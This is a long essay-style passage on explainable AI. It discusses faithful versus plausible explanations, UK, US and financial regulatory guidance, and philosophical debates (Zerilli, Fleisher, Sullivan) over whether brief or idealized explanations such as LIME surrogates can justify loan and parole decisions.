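Designers who have to keep explanations simple may be tempted to prefer the ones that people find sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that pursuing plausibility is an ethical problem. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the model decided, whereas a system designed to be plausible is built to persuade them that the decision was correct. The conflict is sharpest when the model is wrong, because a plausible explanation would then help conceal a mistake that a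 faithful one would help the person notice.

Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a type of text classifier in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor that receives only those words makes the decision. Researchers had treated the highlights as faithful because the predictor cannot use anything else. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector wrongly classifies the review as negative because "Iran" tended to appear in negative reviews, then passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlighted word looks like a good reason for a negative rating, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have reversed the decision.

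The case is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested real classifiers for hidden signals. They trained another model to guess a classifier's decisions from the positions of the highlighted words, without seeing the words themselves. For one method applied to film reviews, it guessed correctly 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The highlights therefore carried information about the decision that a reader would not expect to find there, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the classifier used the positions.

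Their proposed alternative makes the decision first, using the whole text. The selector then picks out some words, and the system checks that the predictor would reach the same decision from those words alone. The highlight is now presented as some of the evidence supporting the decision, rather than everything that mattered. This makes the explanation less complete but easier to verify. It would not fully solve the problem in the film example, since "disappointed" might pass the check even if "Iran" had caused the original decision. Readers would have to understand that the highlighted words support the decision but may not have caused it.

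### When leaving something out becomes misstatement

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, give the clearest statement of what a simple explanation may omit. They propose "Explanatory AI", in which a system, typically a language model, explains to the person who must act on a recommendation why it makes sense. None of the six nursing staff they interviewed in German home care asked how an algorithm worked; they wanted concrete examples related to their patients. The sample is very small, but the interviews illustrate why designers might want to drop technical detail.

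Meske and colleagues would allow simplification as long as what remains is true of the model. An explanation may leave out computational steps or secondary factors. It may also describe the model more coarsely if it keeps the structure relevant to the decision and is presented to the reader as an approximation. It may never include a reason or causal relation that the model does not support. They treat plausibility as a separate requirement that cannot make up for a lack of fidelity.

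By this test, regardless of the explanation's length, the lender may tell the applicant "You missed payments," even though this omits a rule, but may not say "Your income is low," because this invents one.

The test does not catch every misleading omission. "You missed payments" passes, although it would mislead an applicant who corrected a clerical error and reapplied. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that people can infer more from an explanation than it states. They would allow less omission as the stakes rise, and would let domain experts and the deploying organization decide which factors must always appear. A lender that would rather not publish its second rule would therefore help decide whether applicants need to be told about it.

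### Later guidance and whether it still applies

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, worked with the Turing Institute on broader guidance for organizations that use AI to make decisions about people. The consultation draft of this guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), recommends explanations in layers, with the most relevant information first and the rest easily accessible. In most cases the explanation would include the reasons for the decision and who is responsible for it. The amount of detail depends on the stakes, so a system that sorts complaints at a luxury goods retailer needs much less explanation than one that prioritizes patients in critical care.

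The draft tells organizations to make sure that any technique they use to explain a black box gives "a reliable and accurate representation of the system's behaviour". This requirement is weaker than it may appear, because "behaviour" could mean only the system's outputs, and a surrogate can reproduce those while using different features. Leslie's semantic explanation is more demanding because it has to describe what the parts of the model do.

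The published guidance has an appendix, the ICO's *Annexe 3*, that lists the limitations of each technique. Much of its criticism of LIME and SHAP repeats Leslie's guide almost word for word, so it should not count as a second, independent assessment. It does add a way of checking a surrogate, the statistic $R^2$, which measures how much of the variation in the black box's outputs the surrogate reproduces. The surrogate "refuse if income is below 20,000" agreed with the loan model on 90 of 100 applicants, but its $R^2$ is only 0.32:

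$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{10}{100 \times 0.18 \times 0.82} \approx 0.32$$

The 10 is the number of disagreements, and the denominator is the total squared variation in the model's decisions, based on its 18% refusal rate. $R^2$ therefore shows when a surrogate's agreement rate is high mainly because the model approves most applicants. Like the agreement rate, though, it measures only fidelity to outputs.

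The ICO guidance, finalized in 2020, was never binding. The ICO's *Part 2* describes itself as good practice, not a statutory code. The guidance remains available, but the ICO has had it under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. The ICO also consulted on new guidance about automated decisions until 29 May 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft tells organizations to avoid overly technical explanations of algorithms or code because these may confuse people.

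Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) reports that regulations taking effect on 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and that lawyers expected the code later that year.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and its intended audience should be able to understand them. The explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced the output or how the system works. The system should also operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. NIST treats clarity and accuracy as separate requirements, so an explanation that meets one may still fail the other.

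Financial supervisors have taken up explainability more recently. Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, made it one of the main points for banks to consider in guidance from December 2024, according to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*. In September 2025, the Financial Stability Institute, hosted by the Bank for International Settlements, published *Managing explanations*. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) present only their own views in the paper, so it does not bind any bank or supervisor. They consider explainability essential for accountability, compliance and consumer trust, but say that deep learning models and large language models are often difficult to explain.

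### When no intelligible account is faithful

Guidance calling for a faithful account behind every simple one depends on somebody being able to produce it. Leslie acknowledges that this may be impossible for a whole model, because an explanation has to be simple enough for people to understand and complex enough to capture what the black box does. He says the conflict between these demands "appears to be theoretically inevitable". Explaining single cases avoids some of the difficulty, but the ICO doubts that every model has a simple approximation that works reasonably well even near one case.

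Leslie responds by setting a more modest goal for explanations. A decision tree fitted to a neural network may reveal some of its patterns even if it cannot reproduce them all, and engineers can use partial insights to improve the system. These are good uses of an incomplete or inexact account, but they do not help someone who wants to know why the system refused her, since the tree may be wrong about her case.

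Gilpin and colleagues' remedy of offering more detail does not help here either, because it takes the user closer to the full list of parameters, which is accurate but unintelligible. The distinction Meske and colleagues draw is sound in principle, but applying it requires knowing which reasons the model supports, and for a black box nobody may know that. An organization can then fail the test without intending to mislead.

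Read strictly, Leslie's second condition means that an organization should not deploy a black box if no tool can explain it well enough for the risks involved. He never says this explicitly, and a determined team could interpret "reasonably sufficient" loosely. Financial supervisors may be moving towards a more permissive approach. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* takes Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' paper to imply that regulators may need a middle ground between performance and explainability, so that financial institutions can keep adopting AI. An accurate model might then be acceptable even if explanations of it were poor.

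An organization that deploys such a model can still limit its explanations to claims it has checked, such as the result of rerunning an application without the missed payments. It would have to add that this result does not show how the model combined the applicant's details.

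## Zerilli's reply: an explanation that justifies a decision need not be exhaustive

An explanation that only reports the result of rerunning an application leaves out almost everything about how the model works. Zerilli argues that such an explanation can still let someone assess the decision. He defends it even where a better one is available, and thinks critics such as Rudin and Leslie are wrong to want a fuller, more faithful account behind every simple one.

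Zerilli identifies three aims in research on explainable AI: completeness, realism (his word for fidelity to the computation) and interpretability. An explanation is interpretable if the person affected can understand it, often because it uses the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and goals. These aims conflict in neural networks, so researchers tend to give up completeness and sometimes realism. Zerilli defends that choice only for explanations meant to justify a decision. Engineers who want to control or improve a system may need something else.

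His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who assess a human decision usually need to know only the considerations behind it, stated as the decider's beliefs and goals.
2. A machine that takes over a human's role should, by default, meet the same standard of explanation.
3. Quite apart from that comparison, people can understand a short explanation in terms of beliefs and goals, and if it also predicts what the system does, they have reason to think it cites the factors that were at work.
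4. It makes sense to describe machine learning systems in terms of beliefs and goals.
5. An explanation that has this form and predicts behaviour is therefore often enough for assessing whether a decision was justified, even if it is incomplete or idealized.

The comparison with humans appears only in the first two steps. If the comparison fails, Zerilli can still rely on the claim that brevity and predictive accuracy are enough.

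### The intentional stance

Zerilli takes his account of beliefs and goals from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. This works for anything in principle but is rarely practical for machines or animals. From the design stance, the person ignores the materials and considers how the parts work together, as when predicting what a chainsaw will do from a diagram. From the intentional stance, the person treats the thing as a rational agent and expects it to do whatever best serves its goals, given its beliefs.

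Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move from its electronics or its millions of lines of code would take enormous effort. But someone who assumes that it wants to win, and that it knows the rules and the position, can rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to play one of the best four. The same assumptions help in evaluating the move afterwards. A player who knows chess can judge whether a knight move was good once she learns that the computer chose it because it ranked above the alternatives.

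People explain each other's decisions in the same way. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Mary, who stays home on a Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Nobody who wanted to understand her decision would ask about her neurons.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if people can usefully predict it by treating it as though it had them. Zerilli applies this to neural networks. He doesn't think justification depends on whether anything inside the network corresponds to the beliefs people attribute to it, so his account doesn't require realism about those beliefs.

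### Short explanations that predict

Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. It could scan its members' brains before the vote, but people would learn more from the two or three considerations that mattered to most members, such as protecting local recreational facilities.

A short explanation might still be an invention, so Zerilli also requires it to predict the system's behaviour. The predictions must be "significantly better than chance" and must extend to inputs the system has not met before. He thinks this verifies the explanation because predicting and explaining are the same problem in opposite directions:

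$$f(\text{objective}, \text{environment}) = \text{policy} \qquad f^{-1}(\text{policy}) = (\text{objective}, \text{environment})$$

A system's policy is what it does in each situation. An observer can predict the policy from the system's goal and circumstances, or explain it by working back to the goal and beliefs that most probably produced it.

Being able to predict a system's outputs isn't enough, because a person could predict every output by running a copy of the system and still understand none of them. Even a brief, predictive explanation doesn't establish that the decision was right. Someone who knows the standards of the field, such as fair sentencing or prudent lending, still has to judge the relevant considerations it provides.

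### A parole score in three rules

Zerilli's main illustration is a neural network that rates the risk of prisoners seeking parole. It has 80 inputs and hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons. Zerilli treats the inputs, such as age and number of prior arrests, as the network's beliefs about the particular prisoner. He also attributes general beliefs to it, acquired in training and stored in the strengths of its connections. Stating these general beliefs is the hard part of explaining the network. Zerilli gives three deliberately crude examples, one of which sets limits of 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness and 21 years of age. He predicts that the network will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low risk.

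The table shows a check of his prediction and includes another prisoner, a well-behaved 40-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 9. Zerilli does not specify the limit $n$, and the table is based on the assumption that a first offender is below it.

| Rule | 18-year-old, seriousness 7 | 40-year-old, seriousness 9 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk if seriousness is above 8 and age above 21, otherwise low | Low | High |
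| High risk if the episode count is above $n$, otherwise low | Low | Low |
| Low risk if the prisoner behaved well, otherwise high | Low | Low |

The rules agree about the younger man and conflict about the older one. Zerilli doesn't say which rule would prevail, although he warns that such beliefs may hold only near one decision and may contradict others. A reader could predict the older man's score from the explanation only if it included how the network weighs good behaviour against a serious offence, and a bare list of beliefs leaves that out.

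But the rules do give a parole board something to assess. One of them counts being over 21 against a serious offender, whereas COMPAS gives older people lower scores. The board could ask about this without seeing the network's weights. In Zerilli's own, starker example, someone told that a tool gave him a high-risk score because of his Hispanic heritage and his sibling's conviction for union picketing would know enough to challenge its legality.

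The network's goal adds little to the explanation, since it is only to score prisoners in line with its beliefs, which Zerilli concedes is trivial. A human parole officer might have a secret reason to release a particular prisoner, but Zerilli assumes that a network has no ulterior motives, an assumption that is less safe for newer language models.

### When Zerilli wants a deeper explanation

Zerilli accepts that some decisions need a fuller explanation, most obviously when the one given doesn't reliably predict the output. This may be hard to fix if many inputs contribute about equally to the output, because a list short enough to understand will leave out too many of them.

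Zerilli also suggests expecting deeper explanations from simpler systems, because their workings are less like a human decision and are easy to disclose. This fits current practice, but it gives a company that wants to disclose less a reason to choose a more complicated model.

Sometimes people know a system's reason but cannot tell whether it is a good one. Zerilli mentions a correlation between asthma and recovery from pneumonia. Doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, which improves their chances; asthma itself probably doesn't protect anyone. Someone assessing a recommendation based on this correlation needs to know about the treatment. An exhaustive account of the network might not help, because the missing fact is about hospital care. Zerilli admits that some correlations have no known explanation, and that it would be rash to dismiss them for that reason alone.

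Finally, people who have to repair a malfunctioning system may need to understand it in detail. Zerilli considers all these cases exceptional. He doesn't estimate how many real decisions they cover, and they could be common if networks often spread their reliance over many inputs.

### Do accurate predictions reveal the reasons?

More than one set of beliefs could usually have produced the same behaviour, so working back from behaviour to beliefs usually doesn't give a single answer. In the loan example, suppose someone explains the refusals with "The lender believes that people who earn under 20,000 won't repay," which restates the earlier income surrogate as a belief. This explanation is brief and predicts the model's decision for 90 of the 100 applicants, while randomly refusing the same share of people would match about 69 decisions. But a reviewer who considers a flat income limit unfair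 would condemn the lender for a rule it doesn't have.

Demanding more accurate predictions would not solve the problem. If the 18 refused applicants were the only renters, "the lender distrusts renters" would predict every decision. Zerilli's requirement about new inputs helps if later applicants include renters with good records, but the false explanation will keep predicting correctly as long as renting and the real grounds for refusal coincide. If two descriptions gave the same answer for every possible applicant, he could reasonably say that the choice between them doesn't matter for fairness, but agreement on the actual applicants is a much weaker reason to say so.

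A better test is to change one detail, hold the others fixed and see whether the output changes. Zerilli has good reason to accept this test, since he cites the view that explanations under the law should let an observer determine how far an input influenced the output. But he also discusses a case like Rudin's, in which an explanation cites race although the model uses age and criminal history. He calls the explanation misleading, yet says it would be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It might well alert someone to a racial disparity, but it would be a poor basis for assessing the decision, because whether a tool may use race is a different question from whether it may use criminal history.

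Zerilli's most convincing examples all expose bad reasons. In one, LIME revealed that an image classifier used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Snow isn't a property of wolves, so anyone can dismiss the classification as unjustified without learning more about the network. Showing that a decision is justified is harder, because the explanation may have left out an objectionable factor. The explanation's predictive accuracy gives only limited protection against this. If a lender's model had an extra rule that refused one applicant in 100 because of her religion, an explanation that omitted the rule could still predict the other 99 decisions correctly.

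### What the COMPAS study found

Zerilli cites evidence that a few beliefs can be enough to predict a complicated tool's output. He says that COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in the United States, turned out to be predictable from an offender's age and number of previous convictions, although it used 137 variables. His source is Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018).

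Zerilli relies on Dressel and Farid's finding that a simple predictor with two features is "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS, meaning that it is about as accurate at predicting who will reoffend. A model can be as accurate as COMPAS without giving the same people the same scores. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, which largely replicated their main result, put the accuracy of COMPAS at 65%. Two tools that are each right about 65% of defendants could agree about everyone, if they make the same mistakes, or about only 30% of defendants, if they make entirely different ones. A two-feature model probably agrees with COMPAS far more often than that, since both take account of age and criminal history, but we can't tell how often from their accuracy alone.

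Dressel and Farid's main result was that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. Participants in the replication were right 64% of the time. These people's reasons for their predictions still would not count as an explanation of the software's scores.

The equal-accuracy finding therefore doesn't support Zerilli's claim. To support it, someone would have to compare the two-feature model's outputs with the scores COMPAS gave the same people. Even a close match would be weak evidence about neural networks, because, as Zerilli notes, COMPAS is not known to use one. His general point may still be right, but he needs better evidence for it.

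### Counterfactuals are incomplete by design

Counterfactual explanations also work by changing inputs and watching the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) consider them as a way to help people understand and contest automated decisions and alter future ones. Zerilli and colleagues include them among the explanations that resemble human reasons. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if 10% or less of her driving had been at night.

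A common way to find a counterfactual for a case $x$ is to look for the nearest alternative that gets a different decision:

$$x' = \arg\min_{z} \; d(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \neq f(x)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $d$ is a distance measure that the designer has to choose. Running the model on $x'$ confirms that the counterfactual is true of its output. But the counterfactual describes only one alternative, so it is incomplete even when the method works perfectly.

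Another applicant to the original lender has no missed payments, an income of 19,000 and six months at her address. The lender refuses her and says, "You would have been approved with an income of 20,000." This is true and gives her something to aim for. But she could easily conclude that the lender refuses everyone who earns less than 20,000, when it would also approve her on her present income after another six months at the same address. The lender tells her one fact or the other depending on how the designer's distance measure compares 1,000 of extra income with six more months at her address.

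A true counterfactual can be more seriously misleading when a decision has two sufficient grounds. The applicant from the earlier example has three missed payments, a low income and a short time at her address. The lender could truthfully tell her, "We would have refused you even if you had paid on time." A reviewer might take this to mean that the missed payments played no part, although they were enough for a refusal on their own. The lender could also truthfully say that it would have refused her with a higher income, or with a longer time at her address. Taken one at a time, the three counterfactuals suggest that none of these facts was a reason for the refusal.

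Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. The reverse test that Sun and colleagues use, which starts from an approved applicant, would identify the missed payments as a ground. Anyone who uses counterfactuals to assess a decision should therefore run the test in both directions. An applicant who just wants to get the loan needs to know only which changes would lead to approval.

### Should machines have to meet only the human standard?

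Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics expect more of machines than of people because they overestimate how transparent people are. The reasons officials give may not reveal what led to their decisions. A loan officer may decide largely on how much he likes the applicant in the first few seconds. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search the precedents to justify it, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility.

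In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords said that no AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should be deployed unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this rule might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that it could keep useful systems out of the fields that would benefit most. They think the standard should depend on how much is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

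*The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a similar argument by a team of psychologists. They say it may harm society to demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people whom we only think we understand. The magazine points out that this depends on the algorithms being more accurate, which someone has to establish for each use.

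Critics of parity might say that public decisions often involve committees, whose members must justify their views to one another. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a justification can sway people whatever its quality. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if he gave a reason, even one as empty as having to make copies. This weakens the case for committees, but it also counts against Zerilli and colleagues' own position. If the form of a reason is enough to persuade people, they may accept an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals whether or not it is true of the model.

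Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. They describe the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people after a faulty sensor misreported the angle of the Boeing 737 Max. From the intentional stance, the control system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation omits the fact investigators most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

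Zerilli finished his 2022 paper before Günther and Kasirzadeh's appeared, but his exception for malfunctions covers this case. He also treats parity as a default that other considerations can outweigh. Their broader point is harder for him to answer. Engineers can inspect and redesign an algorithm in ways that nobody can inspect or redesign a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what it does. Both sides agree that there is reason to make any decision system as transparent as is reasonably feasible. If more transparency is feasible for machines than for people, then there is reason to make machines more transparent.

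The loan example suggests a modest version of this double standard: an explanation of a model's decision need contain no more than we reasonably expect from a person, but it should meet a stricter standard of truth because a model is easier to check. A loan officer cannot forget an application and judge it again with one detail changed, but a lender can rerun its model as often as it likes, so it has little excuse for giving an applicant a reason it hasn't tested.

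Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that the intentional stance works for every network. They imagine an image classifier that relies on a quantity such as

$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

where each $x$ is the colour value of one pixel. No everyday belief corresponds to this quantity. It may be true that the classifier would have seen a dog if one pixel had been blue, but that fact may not help anyone predict its answer for the next picture. They add that nobody can check whether a more intelligible approximation captures the network's genuine reasons.

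Zerilli would deny that an attributed belief has to match an internal quantity. "It looks for snow" can be a good explanation of the wolf classifier even if no single part of the network represents snow, provided that adding or removing snow changes the answer as predicted. The objection about prediction is stronger, and he accepts that a deeper account is needed where no brief one predicts reliably. But he also says that most attempts to understand how a neural network's parts produce a decision fail. Günther and Kasirzadeh fall back on explanations of the design, which may tell an applicant nothing she can use. In such cases the person affected may get no adequate explanation on either view, and neither paper says whether an organization should then stop using the model.

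An article on *Verfassungsblog*, a site about constitutional law, defends the human standard for a different reason. It argues that the standard keeps public agencies fully responsible for decisions they make with AI, because people can still question the agency in ordinary language. This is an advantage if the official has weighed the case herself, but if she has simply adopted the model's output, she can't give the reasons behind it unless somebody has found out what they are.

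### Moral reasons in place of explanations

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree with Zerilli that people don't need an account of the computation, but go further. They distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, a man donates blood because he wants to know whether he has an infection and can't be bothered to see his doctor. That explains his action but doesn't justify it, since he could put patients at risk and his doctor could have tested him. They argue that post-hoc explanations are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to, so organizations should offer normative reasons and leave the moral reasoning to people.

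Babic and colleagues compare justifying an automated decision to an appeal, in which the court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to discover what actually led her to the decision. Similarly, a patient who is low on the waiting list for a kidney should hear how his need and his chance of a successful transplant compare with those of other patients. He could not judge from LIME weights whether his place on the list was fair. They conclude that people affected by automated decisions need a right to a justification, not to an explanation.

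They also doubt that LIME or SHAP could support the intentional stance, because they think nothing like beliefs and desires can emerge from a mechanistic procedure. Zerilli's paper already contains an answer. He attributes beliefs to a network because doing so helps people predict it, which is all Dennett's account requires. He also accepts that an explanation only purports to justify a decision, so someone still has to apply moral or professional standards.

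Zerilli wants the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the decision. Suppose a third lender's model refuses everyone from one neighbourhood, and the applicant with three missed payments lives there. The lender could point out that missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan. Her refusal therefore looks justified if we consider only normative reasons, but the model would have refused her even if she had never missed a payment.

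Babic and colleagues could reply that a justification must also consider how a system distributes benefits and harms, and that this would reveal the neighbours' refusals. This would protect applicants if somebody had the records and examined them. But it gives an individual applicant little to use in an appeal, because she sees only her own case.

Judging the outcomes may also require knowing what produced them. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as white patients. They say the policy could be defensible if the white patients really were sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's measure of sickness missed illness in Black patients. Telling these cases apart requires finding out what the measure responds to. They acknowledge in a footnote that even their appeal court would consider motives if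 there were evidence of a bribe. A moral justification therefore sometimes depends on an explanation, though the explanation could be as short as the ones Zerilli defends if somebody had checked that it was true.

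## The defence of inexact explanations as idealizations

An explanation can leave out a great deal and still be true, but many post-hoc explanations are false as well as incomplete. For example, LIME represents a neural network as a weighted sum of a few inputs, although the network does not compute its output that way. Zerilli accepts idealized explanations if they predict well, but other philosophers have defended them more fully by comparing them with scientific models.

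An idealization is a deliberate departure from the truth that makes something easier to understand. In *SIDEs*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024) gives the London Tube map as an example. Its designers left out detail, but they also drew straight lines where the real tunnels bend.

### The rationalization objection

The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses the name "rationalization objection" for the suspicion that a surrogate supplies a convenient story instead of an explanation. He finds it in Rudin's work and in a 2021 article on health care by Babic and three co-authors, who warned of "ersatz understanding". He reconstructs the objection roughly as follows:

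1. The explanation is a model that computes a different function from the black box.
2. It sometimes gives a different output.
3. A model with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So post-hoc explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

The claim that the understanding is too slight to be useful is milder than what the critics wrote. Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute something different from the black box and make mistakes, and he agrees with Rudin that a surrogate without mistakes would make the black box unnecessary. But he argues that these faults don't rule out understanding, because scientists gain understanding from models with both.

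His main example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of a gas to the amount of gas $n$, with $R$ a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another, which is true of no real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for both and is harder to use. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures less than half a percent apart. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. Physicists know in advance that the simple law will do badly at high pressure, and a student who learns it still understands something new about gases.

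Biologists' model of food sharing among vampire bats departs further from the truth. Bats that have fed will share blood with bats that have not, and biologists explain how this could evolve by treating it as a repeated game in which sharing benefits the sharer in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Limited resources and the chance involved in sexual reproduction do affect which traits spread, but biologists leave them out on purpose to isolate the effect of reciprocity.

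### Fleisher's conditions

Fleisher holds that a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation containing information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. A falsehood can aid understanding by making the model simple enough to grasp. It can also signal that a factor makes no difference. For example, physicists set the effect of molecular interactions to exactly zero, a value so obviously wrong that competent users take it to mean the interactions can be ignored. Finally, a falsehood can direct attention to one causal pattern by suppressing others that are just as real, as in the bat model.

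He treats these benefits as evidence that a misrepresentation is an idealization rather than a mistake. They aren't proof, because anyone can invent a simple model that is wrong. The model must also succeed by ordinary scientific standards, such as fitting the observations and making useful predictions.

Fleisher argues that LIME can meet these conditions. People can work out its weighted sum with pen and paper. It greys out the parts of a picture that it treats as unimportant, which he compares to the physicists' zero. It also focuses on cases similar to the one being explained, so it picks out small changes, which an applicant is more likely to be able to make. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, similarly compares surrogates that imitate a whole black box, such as short rule lists, to scientists' toy models.

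Fleisher says that nothing in principle prevents LIME from providing understanding, but admits that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features matter and that successful uses may still be rare. He also sets a stricter condition for explanations that are supposed to justify a decision: the reasons they give must be true. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low, income must have driven the decision. His defence therefore doesn't support using the surrogate "refuse if income is below 20,000" to justify a refusal, even if the surrogate is simple and often agrees with the model.

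### Does the recipient know what is false?

A physicist can use the ideal gas law safely because she knows what it distorts and when the distortion matters. Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, doubt that anyone knows this about a surrogate for a neural network. Scientists choose what to leave out of a model, so they have some idea of how much the omissions matter. Nobody knows how the network turns its input into an output, so nobody can say how a surrogate simplifies it or when the missing features might become important. Knoks and Raleigh still side with Fleisher on the question of principle.

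The LIME fit for the loan applicant gave a weight of 0.56 to her missed payments and 0.22 each to her income and address, plus a constant of 0.15. If a total above 0.5 counts as a refusal, the fit matches the lender's decision on all eight variants, which Fleisher would call perfect local faithfulness. A reader who knew the constant and the cut-off could also recover the lender's rules. Missed payments alone are enough for a refusal (0.71), and so are income and address together (0.59), but neither income nor address is enough alone (0.37).

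The same method does worse on the second lender from the earlier example, which refuses people only if they have missed payments and also have either a low income or a short time at their address. The weights are now 0.89, 0.22 and 0.22, and the constant is −0.30. With missed payments alone, the sum is 0.59, which counts as a refusal, but this lender would approve that variant. The applicant would wrongly conclude that a higher income and a longer stay at her address could not get her the loan. The two sets of weights look alike, and the usual measure of fit would not reveal the error, because the sum accounts for 82% of the variation in the second lender's answers, against 60% for the first.

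A lender could find this error by running its model on the eight variants, but physicists can rarely test a gas so easily. Knoks and Raleigh's worry is more serious for a model with hundreds of inputs, because nobody can try every combination and the surrogate gives little indication of which to try.

Whether an idealization is flagged depends heavily on the audience. Physicists recognize that setting molecular interactions to zero is a simplification because they already know that molecules interact. A loan applicant who sees a zero beside "address" has no reason to suspect a simplification and will probably take it as a fact about the lender. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, who ran a user study, warn that people tend to overtrust explanations and rely too much on systems that seem transparent. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, points out that explanations can deceive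 people without anyone intending it.

The philosopher Juan Durán, whose work Knoks and Raleigh discuss, compares post-hoc explanations with Ptolemy's model of the planets. Astronomers used that model to predict when planets would appear to move backwards, but it gave them no knowledge of why this happens. Fleisher responds to such doubts by arguing that scientists often have access to a phenomenon only through their models, and judge those models by how well they predict and explain. But Ptolemy's model also predicted fairly well, so predictive success alone can't distinguish a useful idealization from a false explanation.

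### Sullivan's criteria

Sullivan agrees that falsehood is not a problem in itself, but she wants evidence that a particular falsehood is harmless. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a model that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. To reduce computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This simplification did not last, because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

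In her framework, researchers start with the purpose of the explanation. They then identify a practice of idealization that suits this purpose and say what justifies it. Next, they turn the values behind the practice into rules they can test. Finally, they check that the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits. An explanation can fail at any of these stages, or because the stages do not fit together.

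Sullivan uses the example of minimalist idealization, in which scientists distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. The ideal gas law is an idealization of this kind at low pressure and high temperature. This practice is stricter than Fleisher's account, which also allows a model to leave out real influences. The stricter version suits a refused applicant better, because she wants to know what really influenced the decision.

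She proposes several possible tests. If $b$ is the black box and $e$ is the explanation, the main two are

$$\text{map:}\quad e(x) = b(x) \;\text{ for every input } x$$

$$\text{elimination:}\quad b(X \setminus Y) = b(X) \;\text{ for every } Y \subseteq I$$

The map test requires the explanation and the black box to give the same outputs. The elimination test applies to a single decision. $X$ is all the information the black box received about the case, and $I$ is the set of details in $X$ that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any or all of the details in $I$ should leave the decision unchanged. Each test has a weaker, probabilistic version that requires only a success rate above some threshold.

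Suppose a lender offers the surrogate "refuse if income is below 20,000" so that people can assess whether its refusals are justified. The surrogate fails the map test because it disagrees with the model about 10 of the 100 applicants. It would pass a probabilistic version with a threshold of 80%, but Sullivan thinks that threshold may be too low for a claim about causes. She thinks probabilistic tests are better suited to finding faults or bias in a model.

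The surrogate's bigger fault is that it fails the elimination test. It treats missed payments and address as irrelevant, and a lender can "remove" these details by substituting the approved reference applicant's values. Replacing both at once turns the applicant's refusal into an approval. The surrogate would fail the test for all 14 refusals that it predicts correctly, because low income alone is never enough for a refusal.

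The table compares this surrogate with other explanations of the same refusal.

| Explanation | Map | Elimination for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if income is below 20,000 | Fails for 10 of the 100 applicants | Fails |
| Refuse renters, if the 18 refused applicants are the only renters | Passes for all 100 applicants | Fails |
| Refuse if two or more payments are missed | Fails for anyone refused only for low income and a short time at their address | Passes |
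| LIME's three weights | Passes for the eight variants | Nothing to remove |

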